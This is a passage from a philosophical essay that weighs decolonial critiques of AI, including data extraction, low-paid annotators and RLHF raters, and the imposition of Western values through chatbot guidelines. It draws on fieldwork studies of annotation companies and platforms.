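Race also determined who counted as a knower. European philosophers saw knowledge as a relation between a subject who reasons and an object the subject studies. Quijano argues that Europeans came to think only their own culture could contain subjects, so other peoples could only be objects to be studied or ruled. He sees the same pattern in anthropology, where Western scholars studied everyone else but hardly anyone studied the West, except in parodies such as one about the rituals of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards).

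The colonised therefore had knowledge but lacked epistemic authority, the standing to have one's judgement count. Colonisers took what local people knew about mining, farming and engineering while suppressing their ways of producing and recording knowledge. A Spaniard could learn from an Andean metalworker how to smelt silver ore and still think the metalworker had nothing to teach. Later, the colonisers taught European culture to a chosen few, and others began to want it because it gave access to power. This may help explain why people sometimes welcome imposed values.

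Muldoon and Wu call the whole system the colonial matrix of power. They take its four domains from the theorist Walter Mignolo:

- Economy covers the taking of land, the exploitation of labour and the control of natural resources.
- Authority covers institutions and the army.
- Gender and sexuality covers the family and education.
- Knowledge and subjectivity covers what counts as knowledge, education again, and how people come to see themselves.

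Drawing up such a list requires telling its items apart, so a defender of the separation objection can accept the matrix as a classification. She would dispute only the claim that the economy and knowledge are too closely connected for reformers to address them separately.

### Muldoon and Wu's argument

Muldoon and Wu apply this theory to AI, concentrating on the economy and knowledge. They begin with what they call the colonial supply chain. Africa produces about 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and mining it in the Democratic Republic of Congo has polluted water and damaged ecosystems. The people living closest to such minerals often gain the least from them. This resembles colonial trade, though the same metals go into phones and many other products unrelated to AI. One of Muldoon and Wu's examples of toxic mining waste comes from China, which they describe as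 both a past victim of European powers and an expansionist power itself.

Muldoon and Wu next claim that digital labour is divided internationally, with the good jobs in the West and the bad ones elsewhere. Outside the United States, the largest groups of microworkers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms, are in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, all former colonies, as the theory would predict. But most poor countries are former colonies, so a company that cared only about cheap labour and a good internet connection would probably have chosen much the same places. Muldoon and Wu can reply that colonial rule helped make labour cheap there.

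Finally, they argue that AI strengthens the dominance of Western knowledge. They draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Some of it concerns training data. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers widely used to train image-recognition systems, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.
- Other evidence concerns what systems produce. Commercial facial-analysis programs had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, and an algorithm that judged a beauty contest across 100 countries chose winners of whom 86% were white.
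- They also point out that the people who design AI systems are mostly white, male and highly educated.

A company whose software misreads a third of the faces in some groups of women would call that a mistake by its own standards, so this example shows poor performance more than imposed values. The beauty contest is better evidence of imposed values, because people disagree about what beauty is.

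Muldoon and Wu present the division of labour as leading to the dominance of Western knowledge, writing that "this perpetuates hegemonic knowledge production". But little of their evidence supports that step, because it concerns where pictures and text come from and who works on the engineering teams. Low-paid annotators appear only in passing, among the people whose decisions can add bias to a dataset. The researchers who built ImageNet collected photographs from the web and paid online workers to check what the photographs showed. Paying those workers three times as much would not have added any photographs from India. The evidence on developers suggests that companies need to hire differently, which they could do without raising any annotator's pay.

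Muldoon and Wu's section on labour offers a more promising way to connect the economic complaint with epistemic authority. They report that platforms anonymise workers and give them few ways to talk to clients, and that the industry celebrates its engineers as highly skilled while keeping labellers out of sight. A belief that labelling takes no skill could both hold down pay and justify ignoring what labellers think. Muldoon and Wu do not develop this idea when they turn to knowledge.

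### What "linked" could mean

Muldoon and Wu say that the imbalances of power in AI production are "inextricably linked" to the continuing effects of colonialism. Exploitation and imposed values could be linked to each other in at least three senses, which need different evidence and would weaken different parts of the separation objection.

| Sense of "linked" | The claim | Evidence needed | What it would defeat |
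|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin | Colonial rule produced both the conditions that keep data workers cheap and the habit of treating Western values as universal | A historical trail from colonial rule to each, and comparisons with places that escaped colonial rule | The idea that the two wrongs have unrelated histories |
| Present cause | One wrong now produces or sustains the other | Cases where a change in one, with other things equal, changes the other | The idea that each wrong needs its own remedy |
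| Part of the other | Imposing values on people, or dismissing their judgement, is part of what exploiting them consists in | An argument that nobody could fully describe the exploitation without mentioning the imposition | The idea that each wrong can occur without the other, at least for this kind of exploitation |

There is fairly good evidence that exploitation and imposed values have a common origin. British rule gave English its status in Kenyan schools, and English is one reason Nairobi is convenient for a company that wants English text labelled. The same history makes it easier to sell Kenyans a chatbot that works best in English. Ethiopia doesn't fit as well, because it escaped colonial rule apart from an Italian occupation between 1936 and 1941, yet the woman in Addis Ababa still received advice that assumed a foreign outlook. Quijano could answer that European culture became a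 model far beyond the colonies. That is plausible, but it means that a country's own colonial past cannot explain everything a chatbot tells its people.

Even if exploitation and imposed values have a common origin, one reform might not repair both. Britain left many of its colonies with railways from the interior to a port and with a criminal code written by British officials. Both served the empire, but building a railway between two inland towns does not change the criminal code.

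A present cause would matter much more for policy. To look for one, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same text, have raters in the same city judge the answers under the same instructions, and pay one group $2 an hour and the other $6. If the two models then gave similar advice about marriage, elders and jobs abroad, low pay would not be making the advice foreign. The better-paid raters might work more carefully, but that would only make the model follow the company's instructions more closely. One could also test for the reverse effect by checking whether companies that assume Western judgement is better pay non-Western workers less for the same task.

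In *So, what's wrong with colonialism?*, the legal scholar Saeed (2024) comes closest to the view that one wrong is part of the other. Saeed argues that the foundational wrong of colonialism was epistemic injustice, which denied the existence and the traditions of the colonised. Saeed does not think this injustice caused colonialism, since greed for wealth, markets and slave labour can explain why colonisers set out. But Saeed thinks nobody can completely disconnect it from the other harms, because without it the massacres and seizures of land would not have happened, "at least not so readily". That qualification weakens the claim. If epistemic injustice made the other wrongs easier to commit, it was one of their causes, and a contributing cause is not part of its effect. Someone who underpays people to outline potholes exploits them whatever he thinks of their traditions, so the view that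 one wrong is part of the other could at most be true of one kind of exploitation. Critics would then have to show that data work is of that kind.

The colonial *encomienda* combined exploitation and imposed values in one institution. The Spanish crown gave a colonist the right to labour or tribute from an Indigenous community, and in return he was supposed to protect its members and have them instructed in Christianity. An AI company might make a similar deal by giving a ministry a free homework tutor on condition that it may train future models on the pupils' conversations. The pupils would supply the data and receive the company's values under one contract. But the two wrongs would still be distinct, because the ministry could remove the training clause and keep the tutor, or insist on writing the tutor's rules and let the company keep the data.

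### Ricaurte on data and knowledge

Ricaurte's 2019 version of this reply is about data and does not depend on wages. As Muldoon and Wu summarise it, AI relies on extracting data, from which people create information and knowledge. When data flows mostly to wealthy Western countries, value collects there too. Couldry and Mejias add that Ricaurte traces epistemic violence, meaning harm done to people's ways of knowing, from the first colonies to today's data practices, with particular attention to women, Indigenous peoples and ethnic groups.

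On this account, a single act can have both effects. Suppose a foreign company copies the birth records of a rural maternity hospital and uses them to build a program that scores how risky each pregnancy is. The hospital loses whatever a fair deal would have paid. The company also decides what counts as a risk, and may leave out things the local midwives watch for. Quijano argued that European thinkers saw both knowledge and property as relations between an individual and a thing, when both are relations between people. The company likewise treats the records as its property and the risk score as its discovery, though neither would exist without the women and the midwives.

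If the remedy for taking data is money, the imposed values still need a separate remedy, because even a generous fee would leave the midwives' observations out of the score. But if the hospital could refuse to hand over the records, it could demand both a fee and a seat on the committee that defines risk. So Ricaurte's argument is a good reason to give people control over their data and a much weaker reason to treat payment as a remedy for both wrongs. Control works best when the company can't get equivalent records from another hospital.

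Ricaurte's complaint also seems to conflict with Muldoon and Wu's evidence from ImageNet. She objects that companies take too much from poorer countries, whereas ImageNet, with 1% of its pictures from India, seems to contain too little. Both complaints can be justified, because a company may record everything Indian users click on and still know little about what an Indian wedding looks like. But the obvious way to make ImageNet fairer to India is to gather many more Indian photographs, and unless somebody asks and pays the photographers, that would be more of the taking Ricaurte objects to.

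### Mumford's objection from inside decolonial thought

Densua Mumford, who studies international relations, agrees with Quijano about coloniality and criticises Couldry and Mejias for giving it too little weight, a concern Muldoon and Wu share. She thinks "data colonialism" usefully explains the hunt for ever more data but remains mainly a theory of resource extraction. For her, the central decolonial insight is that Europe convinced itself and others that it saw the world from an objective position and could make claims that held for everyone.

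Her worry is partly practical. A liberal could accept everything Couldry and Mejias say about extraction and respond with narrow legal measures on privacy and surveillance, and a government could respond by keeping data under national control. Neither would have to question anyone's claim to universal knowledge. Mumford compares this with the end of empire, when legal changes removed colonial governments but left coloniality in place.

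For example, a country might require companies to get consent for medical records and pay well for them. A company complies and trains a program on the records to detect depression, using a definition from American textbooks that puts low mood first. The program misses the many patients there who describe their depression as pain or exhaustion. The company has taken nothing without consent, but local doctors still have no say in what counts as depression.

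This case strongly supports the separation objection, because a government fully remedies the economic wrong and leaves the other wrong untouched. Yet Mumford wants critics to put the question of knowledge at the centre of the subject. She sees capitalism as one part of the colonial matrix, bound up with race, gender and class. She also thinks the coloniality that survived independence fostered new forms of colonial power, including data colonialism. If she is right, a country that stops the extraction but leaves claims to universal knowledge unchallenged should expect the extraction to return in another form.

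The historical evidence for that prediction is mixed. After the American Civil War, formerly enslaved people in the South soon faced sharecropping, debt and convict labour under white officials who still thought them unfit to govern. This fits Mumford's view, since the old contempt survived abolition and exploitation returned. But in Britain, women and teenagers in textile mills won a ten-hour working day in 1847, decades before women could vote in parliamentary elections, and the limit lasted although few employers respected their judgement. Economic reforms can therefore last without a change in whose judgement counts, though they may be easier to reverse where contempt for the workers is strongest.

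### Whether colonialism has a fixed core

Couldry and Mejias reject an older Marxist view that slavery and the plantation were a primitive stage that industrial capitalism left behind. Citing the historian Sven Beckert, they point out that close control of every part of a worker's day, a mark of industrial capitalism, had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South. They argue that colonialism and capitalism share one history, so an account of data that mentions only capitalism is incomplete.

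Couldry and Mejias are less consistent about what makes something colonial. In *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias writes that they look past the form and content of European colonialism to its historical function, dispossession. But when they answer critics who object that their theory leaves out physical violence, they say the core of colonialism is a claim to the world's resources in the name of universal reason. If the core is dispossession, Mumford is right that theirs is a theory of extraction. If it is the universal claim, knowledge was central all along, and the theory connects exploitation and imposed values more closely. On this reading, a company feels entitled to everyone's data because it believes its way of knowing is valid everywhere. Few companies say this so bluntly, and many would collect the data for the revenue alone.

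Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects that Couldry and Mejias have an "essentialist" conception of colonialism that overlooks its historical and material roots. The objection applies especially to China. Calzati argues that the spread of data collection results from a complex network of technologies and interests, held together by an abstract digital way of reasoning, and that researchers should study it through fieldwork.

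Couldry and Mejias reply to a related charge, that their general theory is itself colonising because it treats many local struggles as one. They say they describe a way of thinking that claims to apply everywhere, without assuming that its effects are the same everywhere, and they agree that people resist data collection differently in different places. This reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem about essence. Someone who grants that the effects vary can still ask why this one feature, out of all that colonial powers did, should decide what counts as colonial today. Their description of the decolonial approach as "transhistorical" will not reassure a critic who thinks they have paid too little attention to history.

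The linkage reply also has difficulty with China, which Couldry and Mejias identify as one of data colonialism's two centres. Quijano's theory connects labour and knowledge through a racial ranking with Europeans at the top. That ranking doesn't explain why a Chinese company thinks it may collect data from Chinese users, and the values in the company's products need not be Western. The company may still exploit its users and impose values on them, but a critic would need another account of how the two wrongs are connected.

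Couldry and Mejias come close to the separation objection when they discuss action. They write that struggles against data extraction must always address both particular uses of technology and the knowledge and stories that justify those uses. A movement that has to do both can't assume that succeeding at one will settle the other.

### The Marxist version

The "historical-materialist" roots that Calzati mentions go back to Marx. Historical materialists hold that the way a society produces things, and who owns the means of producing them, largely explains its laws, politics and ideas. On this view, colonisers wanted land and labour first and developed ideas about race to justify taking them. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Couldry and Mejias quote, wrote that colonisers "set out to create wealth" and did not start out with a racial doctrine.

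A Marxist can explain the chatbot's advice without supposing that anyone at the company wanted to spread American ideas about families. The company makes most of its money in rich countries, so it tailors the product to customers there. It trains the model on the text cheapest to collect in bulk, much of it in English. It hires raters where wages are low and gives them guidelines written for its main market. The low pay and the foreign outlook both follow from the pursuit of profit. On this view, if the public or the workers owned the company, its values would change too.

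This explanation is simple and fairly persuasive, but it conflates exploitation with other economic facts. The location of customers and the price of text can both affect a chatbot's values, but neither is the exploitation of a worker. A company that paid its raters well would still have the same customers and the same English text. To connect the wrongs, a Marxist has to appeal to ownership, as Vrousalis does in his account of exploitation. Ownership might then cause both the wages and the rules, in which case neither wrong would cause the other.

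Researchers could test that idea by comparing models from companies, universities and non-profits that were trained on similar text. If the non-profit models showed the same Western tilt as the commercial ones, the text would explain the tilt better than the profit motive does. A Marxist could answer that non-profits still depend on a web that commercial firms largely built, but that answer would make the theory harder to test.

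People who agree that exploitation and imposed values form one system can still disagree about where to start. Quijano puts the decolonisation of knowledge first, because he thinks it makes it possible for peoples to exchange experiences and meanings on equal terms. A Marxist would start with ownership and expect ideas to change as a result. If a ministry had money for only one project, Quijano's view would favour paying local scholars to write the categories its AI systems use, while the Marxist view would favour buying its own data centre. Eurozine's *Transmodernity, border thinking, and global coloniality*, a decolonial essay, asks how critics can get beyond both economic reductionism, which explains everything by the economy, and culturalism, which explains everything by culture.

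## The reply that low-paid data workers are denied a say in AI values

Raters are paid to judge which of a chatbot's answers is better, so they sell their judgement as well as their time. If exploitation and imposed values have a common cause inside the AI industry, rating work is a good place to look for it. Muldoon and Wu's remarks about labellers suggest this, but they did not go on to examine the rating process.

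The argument is that a company gets ratings cheaply by hiring strangers by the task and replacing any who leave or fall short. Workers are interchangeable only if they give much the same answers, so the company treats a different answer as a mistake. If this is right, the method that keeps the work cheap also takes away the workers' epistemic authority, and the model learns the company's values instead of theirs.

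### From the guidelines to the trained model

Companies organise rating in different ways, but the process usually has five steps:

1. The client, often an AI developer, writes guidelines that define a good answer, with examples.
2. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one that the guidelines favour.
3. The platform or contractor mixes hidden test items into her work. The client has already chosen the correct answer to each of them.
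4. Software compares her choices with the client's and gives her a score. A low score can cost her pay, better tasks or her account.
5. The client uses the ratings that remain to train the scoring model and, through it, the chatbot.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found that software on platforms Venezuelans used checked workers' answers in three ways. It gave workers the same item twice to see whether they were consistent, compared their answers with existing labels, and compared answers from different workers, treating the most common one as correct.

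Clients also choose who rates. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers screen annotators in advance and typically prefer a minimum level of education. Menick and colleagues used a "super group" of annotators who had often agreed with experts. Annotators still disagree, however. Anthropic's researchers reported 63% agreement among theirs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

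Clients have a good reason to check raters, because many people don't read the online tasks they are paid to do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked 400 online recruits to choose between pairs of research summaries and discarded the answers of 187. Most of the 187 had failed to follow an instruction, placed in the middle of the text, to click the left button. This kind of check catches careless workers whatever their opinions are, whereas comparing answers with the client's preferred ones can also catch careful workers who disagree.

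### A rater who fails the test

Suppose a rater in Kampala must match the client's answers on 85% of 20 hidden test items to stay on a platform. She matches on all 16 items that concern facts, spelling and clarity. The other four concern respect for elders. In one, a young man asks how to tell his father that he won't take over the family shop. One answer advises him to say so plainly that evening, and the other to ask an uncle to raise it first. The client's guidelines favour directness. She chooses the uncle, because where she lives it is an insult for a son to refuse his father to his face. She disagrees with the client on all four items, scores 80%, and the platform removes her. If she had matched the client on one more item, she would have stayed.

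Her score alone doesn't distinguish her from a worker who made four careless mistakes. But the chance that four random mistakes would fall on exactly these four items is 1 in 4,845. So the client could recognise her disagreement from data it already has, by looking at which items she missed.

Suppose 100 people do this work, and 30 of them share her view of elders while the other 70 agree with the client. The table shows how they would vote on a new question like the one about the shop.

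| What happens to the 30 | Votes for asking the uncle | Votes for speaking directly | Share for asking the uncle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests them | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| They fail the test and lose access | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| They copy the client's answer to keep the job | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The client's answer would have won without the test, and the chatbot might still have given it nearly every time. But the test changes what people can learn from the data. With all 100 votes, the scoring model would put the two answers about 0.85 points apart, and a researcher could see that three raters in ten preferred the uncle. After the test, the raters appear unanimous. A developer who later wanted a model that could give either kind of advice would not see that a minority had disagreed, and might take the unanimity as a sign of good data.

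This calculation doesn't include the hourly wage, and the platform would remove the rater just as quickly if she earned $40 an hour. Her wage matters earlier, when she decides how to answer. If she needs the money for rent, she has a strong reason to learn which answers the client wants and give them, as in the last row of the table. Low pay can therefore lead raters to hide their disagreement, but the scoring model would learn much the same thing if they expressed it.

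The reply is stronger if "cheap" describes the whole arrangement and not just the wage. A supervisor would need ten hours to discuss the four items with each of the 30 raters, at five minutes an item. A platform saves that money by having no supervisors, which leaves raters with no one to argue with. But ten hours is short enough that a client interested in the raters' views could pay for it without raising anyone's wage, so giving raters a say and paying them more are separate expenses.

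### What annotators did in Sofia and Buenos Aires

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how clients and annotators settle such disagreements. In mid-2019 they observed two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that deliberately employ people from poor or vulnerable groups. They also conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of similar companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff of a Berlin computer vision company that buys labelled images.

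The Sofia company employed refugees and migrants from the Middle East. In one project, annotators drew a box around each face in a set of photographs and labelled it with a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no obvious place for Arabs, Kurds or Persians, so the annotators might have struggled to label their own relatives. But they told the researchers the work was easy. When asked how he could tell that a woman was over 65, the annotator who managed the project zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said everything was clear. The company's founder said that when in doubt they usually obeyed the client, because the client's interpretation usually made sense.

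A possible client once asked the Buenos Aires company's team to count vehicles at a petrol station and to invent the categories themselves. The team argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category, but they settled these questions largely by guessing what the client would value. One reviewer recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, after which she concluded that she had been wrong.

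Miceli and colleagues explain this with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people come to accept as natural. On this account, the annotators' agreement shows how well the imposition works. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because both complaint and contentment would count as evidence of imposition. The missing ethnic labels are better evidence, because anyone can see the gap without deciding what the annotators thought. The petrol station project also suggests that removing the guidelines would not by itself give workers authority. As long as the client pays for the result and can reject it, workers have reason to guess what the client wants.

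### Instructions and bans on Venezuelan platforms

Miceli and Posada found more open disagreement. Between 2019 and 2021 they studied the Buenos Aires company and three platforms in Venezuela, holding 55 interviews and analysing 210 instruction documents. They use Michel Foucault's term *dispositif* for the network of instructions, habits and software through which clients' views become normal.

One task asked workers to sort faces as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous. These categories made no sense to many of the Latin American workers, because an American company had taken them from American ideas about race. Another worker, Gonzalo, had to mark hateful posts. He said that the client would not count a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently, and that the platform would mark his own reading as an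 error. If he is right about the client, his case connects workers' lack of a say to the values in the finished filter, because a worker who uses his knowledge of the people a sentence insults is penalised for it, and the filter then lets the insult through.

Workers had few ways to object. They could not change the labels, and on most of the platforms they could not send comments to the client. One worker, Juan, lost his account and the money in it without learning why, and said that people who asked questions in the platform's chat channel got banned too. One platform, when training people to label images for self-driving cars, told them "to think like a machine and not like a human". Workers shared guides in Spanish that explained how to understand a task and avoid a ban. These guides protected their income and also made answers more uniform, since the software treated the majority's answer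 as correct.

The Buenos Aires company is a useful comparison because it cost clients more than the platforms did. Its employees had steady salaries, and managers and team leaders helped its largest client draft instructions. Annotators could take questions to a team leader, who could pass them up to the client. This more expensive arrangement gave annotators more chance to ask questions, as the reply predicts, but the client still had the final say, and the annotators' own concerns hardly ever reached it. To help people with the fewest opportunities, the company also preferred not to hire applicants who seemed able to find work elsewhere, which left it with workers who had the most to lose by arguing.

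These studies may not apply to today's raters. The researchers found the Venezuelan workers through online groups and personal contacts, which may have led them to people with similar views. The tasks mostly involved pictures, search results and hateful posts, and the fieldwork ended before ChatGPT appeared. Judging whether advice to a young man is good leaves more room for opinion than marking a bus in a picture, so disagreement may be more common among chatbot raters than in these studies.

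Some recent projects hire people for their local judgement. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety across languages and cultures, used 12 annotators in India, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. They judged whether an answer was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate, and used written standards for borderline cases. Partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh recruited volunteers to do the same. If those volunteers were unpaid, their situation was the reverse of that of workers on the Venezuelan platforms, who were paid but had no say.

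### Data workers as researchers

When academics do the fieldwork, they still choose the questions and decide which remarks to print. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, lets data workers lead the research in their own workplaces. It is based on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former content moderator in Nairobi, reported on colleagues with mental illness and drug dependence. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama worker, reported on Kenyans who lost their income when the labelling platform Remotasks stopped operating there.

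*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a similar collaboration with the African Content Moderators Union, in which former moderators and labellers helped produce the research. Okinyi, who had been both a labeller and a quality analyst at Sama, also took part. The project aimed to help the union collect information for its campaigns over working conditions. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), researchers used European data protection law for a similar purpose.

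The workers' reports are good evidence of what they want changed, though people who volunteer to investigate an employer are probably more critical than their colleagues. The workers write mainly about pay, health, secrecy and sudden dismissal, and seem to write much less about the moral views of the finished models. This is some evidence that being denied a say in AI values is not central to their grievance.

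These projects restore one kind of epistemic authority. Nobody knows better than a moderator what it is like to watch violent videos for eight hours, and a company that ignores her account ignores the best evidence available. But knowing her job doesn't make her an authority on what a chatbot should tell a stranger about his father. She needs some other reason to be heard on that question, such as knowledge of the place where the stranger lives.

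### Whether raters suffer testimonial injustice

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the British philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her best-known example comes from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in Alabama disbelieves a Black defendant whose evidence shows that he is innocent. A hearer who makes an honest mistake about someone's reliability does not commit testimonial injustice, because prejudice did not cause the mistake.

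The objection that data workers are denied a say in AI values does not obviously apply to people who agree to follow instructions. Exam boards in England include pre-marked scripts among those they send to markers and stop anyone who strays too far from the agreed marks. A history teacher may think the mark scheme undervalues a pupil's argument, and she may be right, but the board doesn't insult her by asking her to apply it. Her job is to apply the board's standard so that thousands of scripts are marked alike. A rater who accepted a job on the same terms seems to be in the same position.

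The comparison fails when a client asks for opinions and then penalizes workers for giving the wrong ones. Miceli and Posada collected one set of instructions that contained both the sentence "We value your individual opinion" and a warning that judges with low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". Developers also describe the results as human preferences. If a rater in Kampala thinks she is giving her own view, and the company tells the public that its chatbot learned what people prefer, then the company has asked for her view and discarded it.

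Even then, Fricker's account requires a prejudice, and the software that removed the rater had no information about her except her answers. Prejudice could enter earlier, in decisions about whom to ask, and Fricker allows that testimonial injustice can happen when people don't ask for someone's view because they assume it is worthless. An intern at the Sofia company thought that sensitive issues about race and gender categories were perhaps "too complicated to explain to refugees", and mentioned their lack of curiosity. She also blamed the staff's lack of vocabulary, and most of the annotators did speak limited English. Her remark is therefore not plain prejudice, though prejudice could easily go unnoticed in remarks like it.

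Evidence of prejudice is clearer in online freelancing generally. Williams and colleagues cite job advertisements that told people from Bangladesh and Pakistan that the site would reject their bids automatically. They also cite a study of Upwork, a freelancing platform, which found that foreign contractors got fewer jobs and earned less than domestic ones for the same type of work. Some workers on Australian platforms in East Asia said the arrangement made them feel like maids beside the better-paid engineers. In cases like these, the same prejudice would lower a group's pay and make it less likely to be heard.

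The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that institutions can deny people credibility without anyone being prejudiced, for example by treating standard grammar as a sign of reliability when only some people had good schools. This describes the rating industry better than individual prejudice does. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) reports that the industry treats defining a problem and its categories as high-value work, separate from "low-skill" annotation. Clients with formal training in data science receive more authority than annotators with relevant experience, and distance and the lack of feedback channels keep the two groups apart. A client who had never thought about Ugandans could still run a system that gives no weight to a Ugandan annotator's knowledge of Uganda.

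### The marks raters leave

The checks can't stop raters from adding something of their own to a model, because no guideline covers everything. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for signs of their backgrounds in raters' judgements of whether text and images were harmful. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both raters' geographical background and their demographic details. They grouped countries into cultural zones using a map based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, where the dataset recorded them.

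They also estimated that roughly 10% of the items were likely to pass as safe if nobody took culture into account, although people from one part of the cultural map would find them unsafe. This supports the claim that removing raters with minority views can make a model worse for some users. But differences between individuals were much larger than differences between zones. Knowing raters' zones reduced the unexplained variation between them by about 5% on average, roughly as much as knowing their demographics. A company that hired a thousand Kenyans and let them rate freely would get a wide range of opinions with a slight regional lean.

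Juzek and Ward found a different kind of trace in vocabulary. They asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after the training that includes human feedback, to continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, and the earlier one less than once. They then made pairs of summaries of similar length and content, one with many of the words the later version favoured and one with few. Their recruits, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, chose the summary with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

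That is a small preference, but training can magnify it. The experiment does not show that African English is responsible, since no recruits from rich countries took part. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations, including the recruits' youth and a habit of treating impressive words as a sign of quality when skimming. The recruits did not favor every such word, choosing the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward compare this with a reaction against "delve" in their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which included an experiment with 201 people in India.

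If raters did help to spread these words, they influenced how millions of people write, though no one had decided that their taste should count. Juzek and Ward make a similar observation and note that the people with this influence are in a precarious economic position. Low-paid raters can therefore have influence without authority. They shape what the client has not thought to write rules about, and they lose that influence when the client notices and adds a rule.

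Bad working conditions might also affect a model directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions. A woman at the end of a nine-hour shift might prefer whichever answer looks longer or more confident, and rest would change her ratings without changing her values. If this effect is large, exploitation damages models, but ending it would not help the young man who would rather ask his uncle.

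### Experts who write the grading criteria

AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and scientists to write rubrics, which are lists of things that should earn or lose marks in an answer. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the criteria, and an AI model then applied them. These experts decide what a good answer is, as the client does in ordinary rating work. They tend to earn far more than labellers.

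The physicians' position partly fits the reply, since pay and authority rise together. But their authority seems to come from having judgement that few people have, which is also why companies pay them well. The same divide exists within former colonies. A cardiologist in Nairobi can help write the criteria, while a labeller there can't and has much the same standing as an American without a degree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) recommends giving annotators in general some of the experts' role by having them help write the guidelines.

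Denying low-paid data workers a say in AI values mainly reflects an ordinary hierarchy of qualifications and employment, but a colonial ranking could be part of it in two ways. First, companies might pay a Kenyan doctor less than an American one for writing the same criteria, or drop her criteria more often when the two disagree. Researchers could check both if companies released the records. Second, companies decide what counts as expertise. An elder who has settled inheritance disputes for thirty years knows a great deal about what families will accept, but he has no certificate, so a recruiter looking for legal experts would never find him. This resembles Quijano's account of colonial schooling. But an elder in rural France might have the same complaint, so the missing certificate does not by itself establish colonialism.

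### Raters in rich countries

The American contractors who rated answers for OpenAI and Google also worked to other people's standards, so a colonial ranking is unlikely to be the whole reason raters have no say. The simpler explanation is that employers set standards and employees apply them, in the United States as well as in Uganda.

The same test can still be harder for raters in one place than in the other. A rater in Kansas City is more likely to have grown up with the client's ideas about directness between fathers and sons, and so to pass the four items without effort. The rater in Kampala has to pretend to share those ideas or leave. Until 1922 the entrance examination for the Indian Civil Service was held only in London and gave many marks for subjects that English schools taught. Indians could sit it under the same rules as everyone else, but very few got in.

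Whether the test in Kampala deserves the comparison depends on what the client uses her ratings for. If the client is building a chatbot for Americans, it has a good reason to prefer American manners, and she is like a British actor who has to learn an American accent for a part. If it sells the same chatbot in Uganda and still marks a Ugandan wrong about Ugandan manners, it treats its own outlook as correct everywhere. Its relationship with her would then be both an ordinary employment hierarchy and an example of the ranking of knowers that Quijano described.

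The case of the Sofia company shows that this ranking can arise without a border between rich and poor countries. Its annotators lived in the European Union and worked for clients mostly in Europe and North America. They had even less say over the ethnic labels than most employees would, because they spoke limited English and the staff doubted that they could follow the issues. Their position as refugees seems to have added to the ordinary workplace hierarchy. Calling this treatment colonial would require further evidence that the staff's low expectations came from colonial ideas about the Middle East rather than from the language barrier.

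### AI feedback without raters

Some developers let another AI do the rating, and Varshney distinguishes two versions of this. The developer either trains a preference model on the rules and uses its choices as feedback, or instructs a language model to respect the rules while it judges.

Suppose the client in the Kampala example dismisses all 100 raters and gives its guidelines to an AI judge. On the question about the shop, the judge produces 100 votes for speaking directly and none for the uncle, as in the last row of the table. The client now has no raters to underpay or ignore, but the chatbot still gives the same advice. The guidelines were enough to produce that advice, as they were for the Oslo firm with its AI rater.

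A defender of the reply could say that AI feedback completes the exclusion of raters, because a company that never valued their judgement no longer needs it. This is a plausible account of some companies' motives, but firms replace workers to save money whether or not they respect them, as many did with bookkeepers when accounting software became cheap. AI feedback on its own is not evidence of a colonial ranking of workers or an employment hierarchy, since there are no raters to rank. The rules that guide the feedback could still contain a colonial ranking if the company treated one society's morality as valid for everybody, but then users would be the ones with reason to complain.

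Replacing raters with an AI judge also removes the accidental influence they had, and the judge can't easily make up for their absence. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the judgements of raters from different cultures and found the models unreliable. After further training, though, the models could pick out items on which raters from different cultures were likely to disagree, which a developer could then send to human raters. The question about the shop might be one of those items. The rater in Kampala would get a say if the developer sent it to her without already marking one answer as correct.

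## Whether market concentration lets a few firms set the values of AI

A company that replaces its raters with an AI judge still writes the judge's guidelines, so it still controls its chatbot's values. That would matter less if many companies with different outlooks offered chatbots, because users who disliked one could choose another. Some critics respond to the separation objection by arguing that the AI industry has too few companies to give users that choice. In their view, the same concentration that sends the industry's income to a few countries also lets a few firms decide what their products treat as good or normal.

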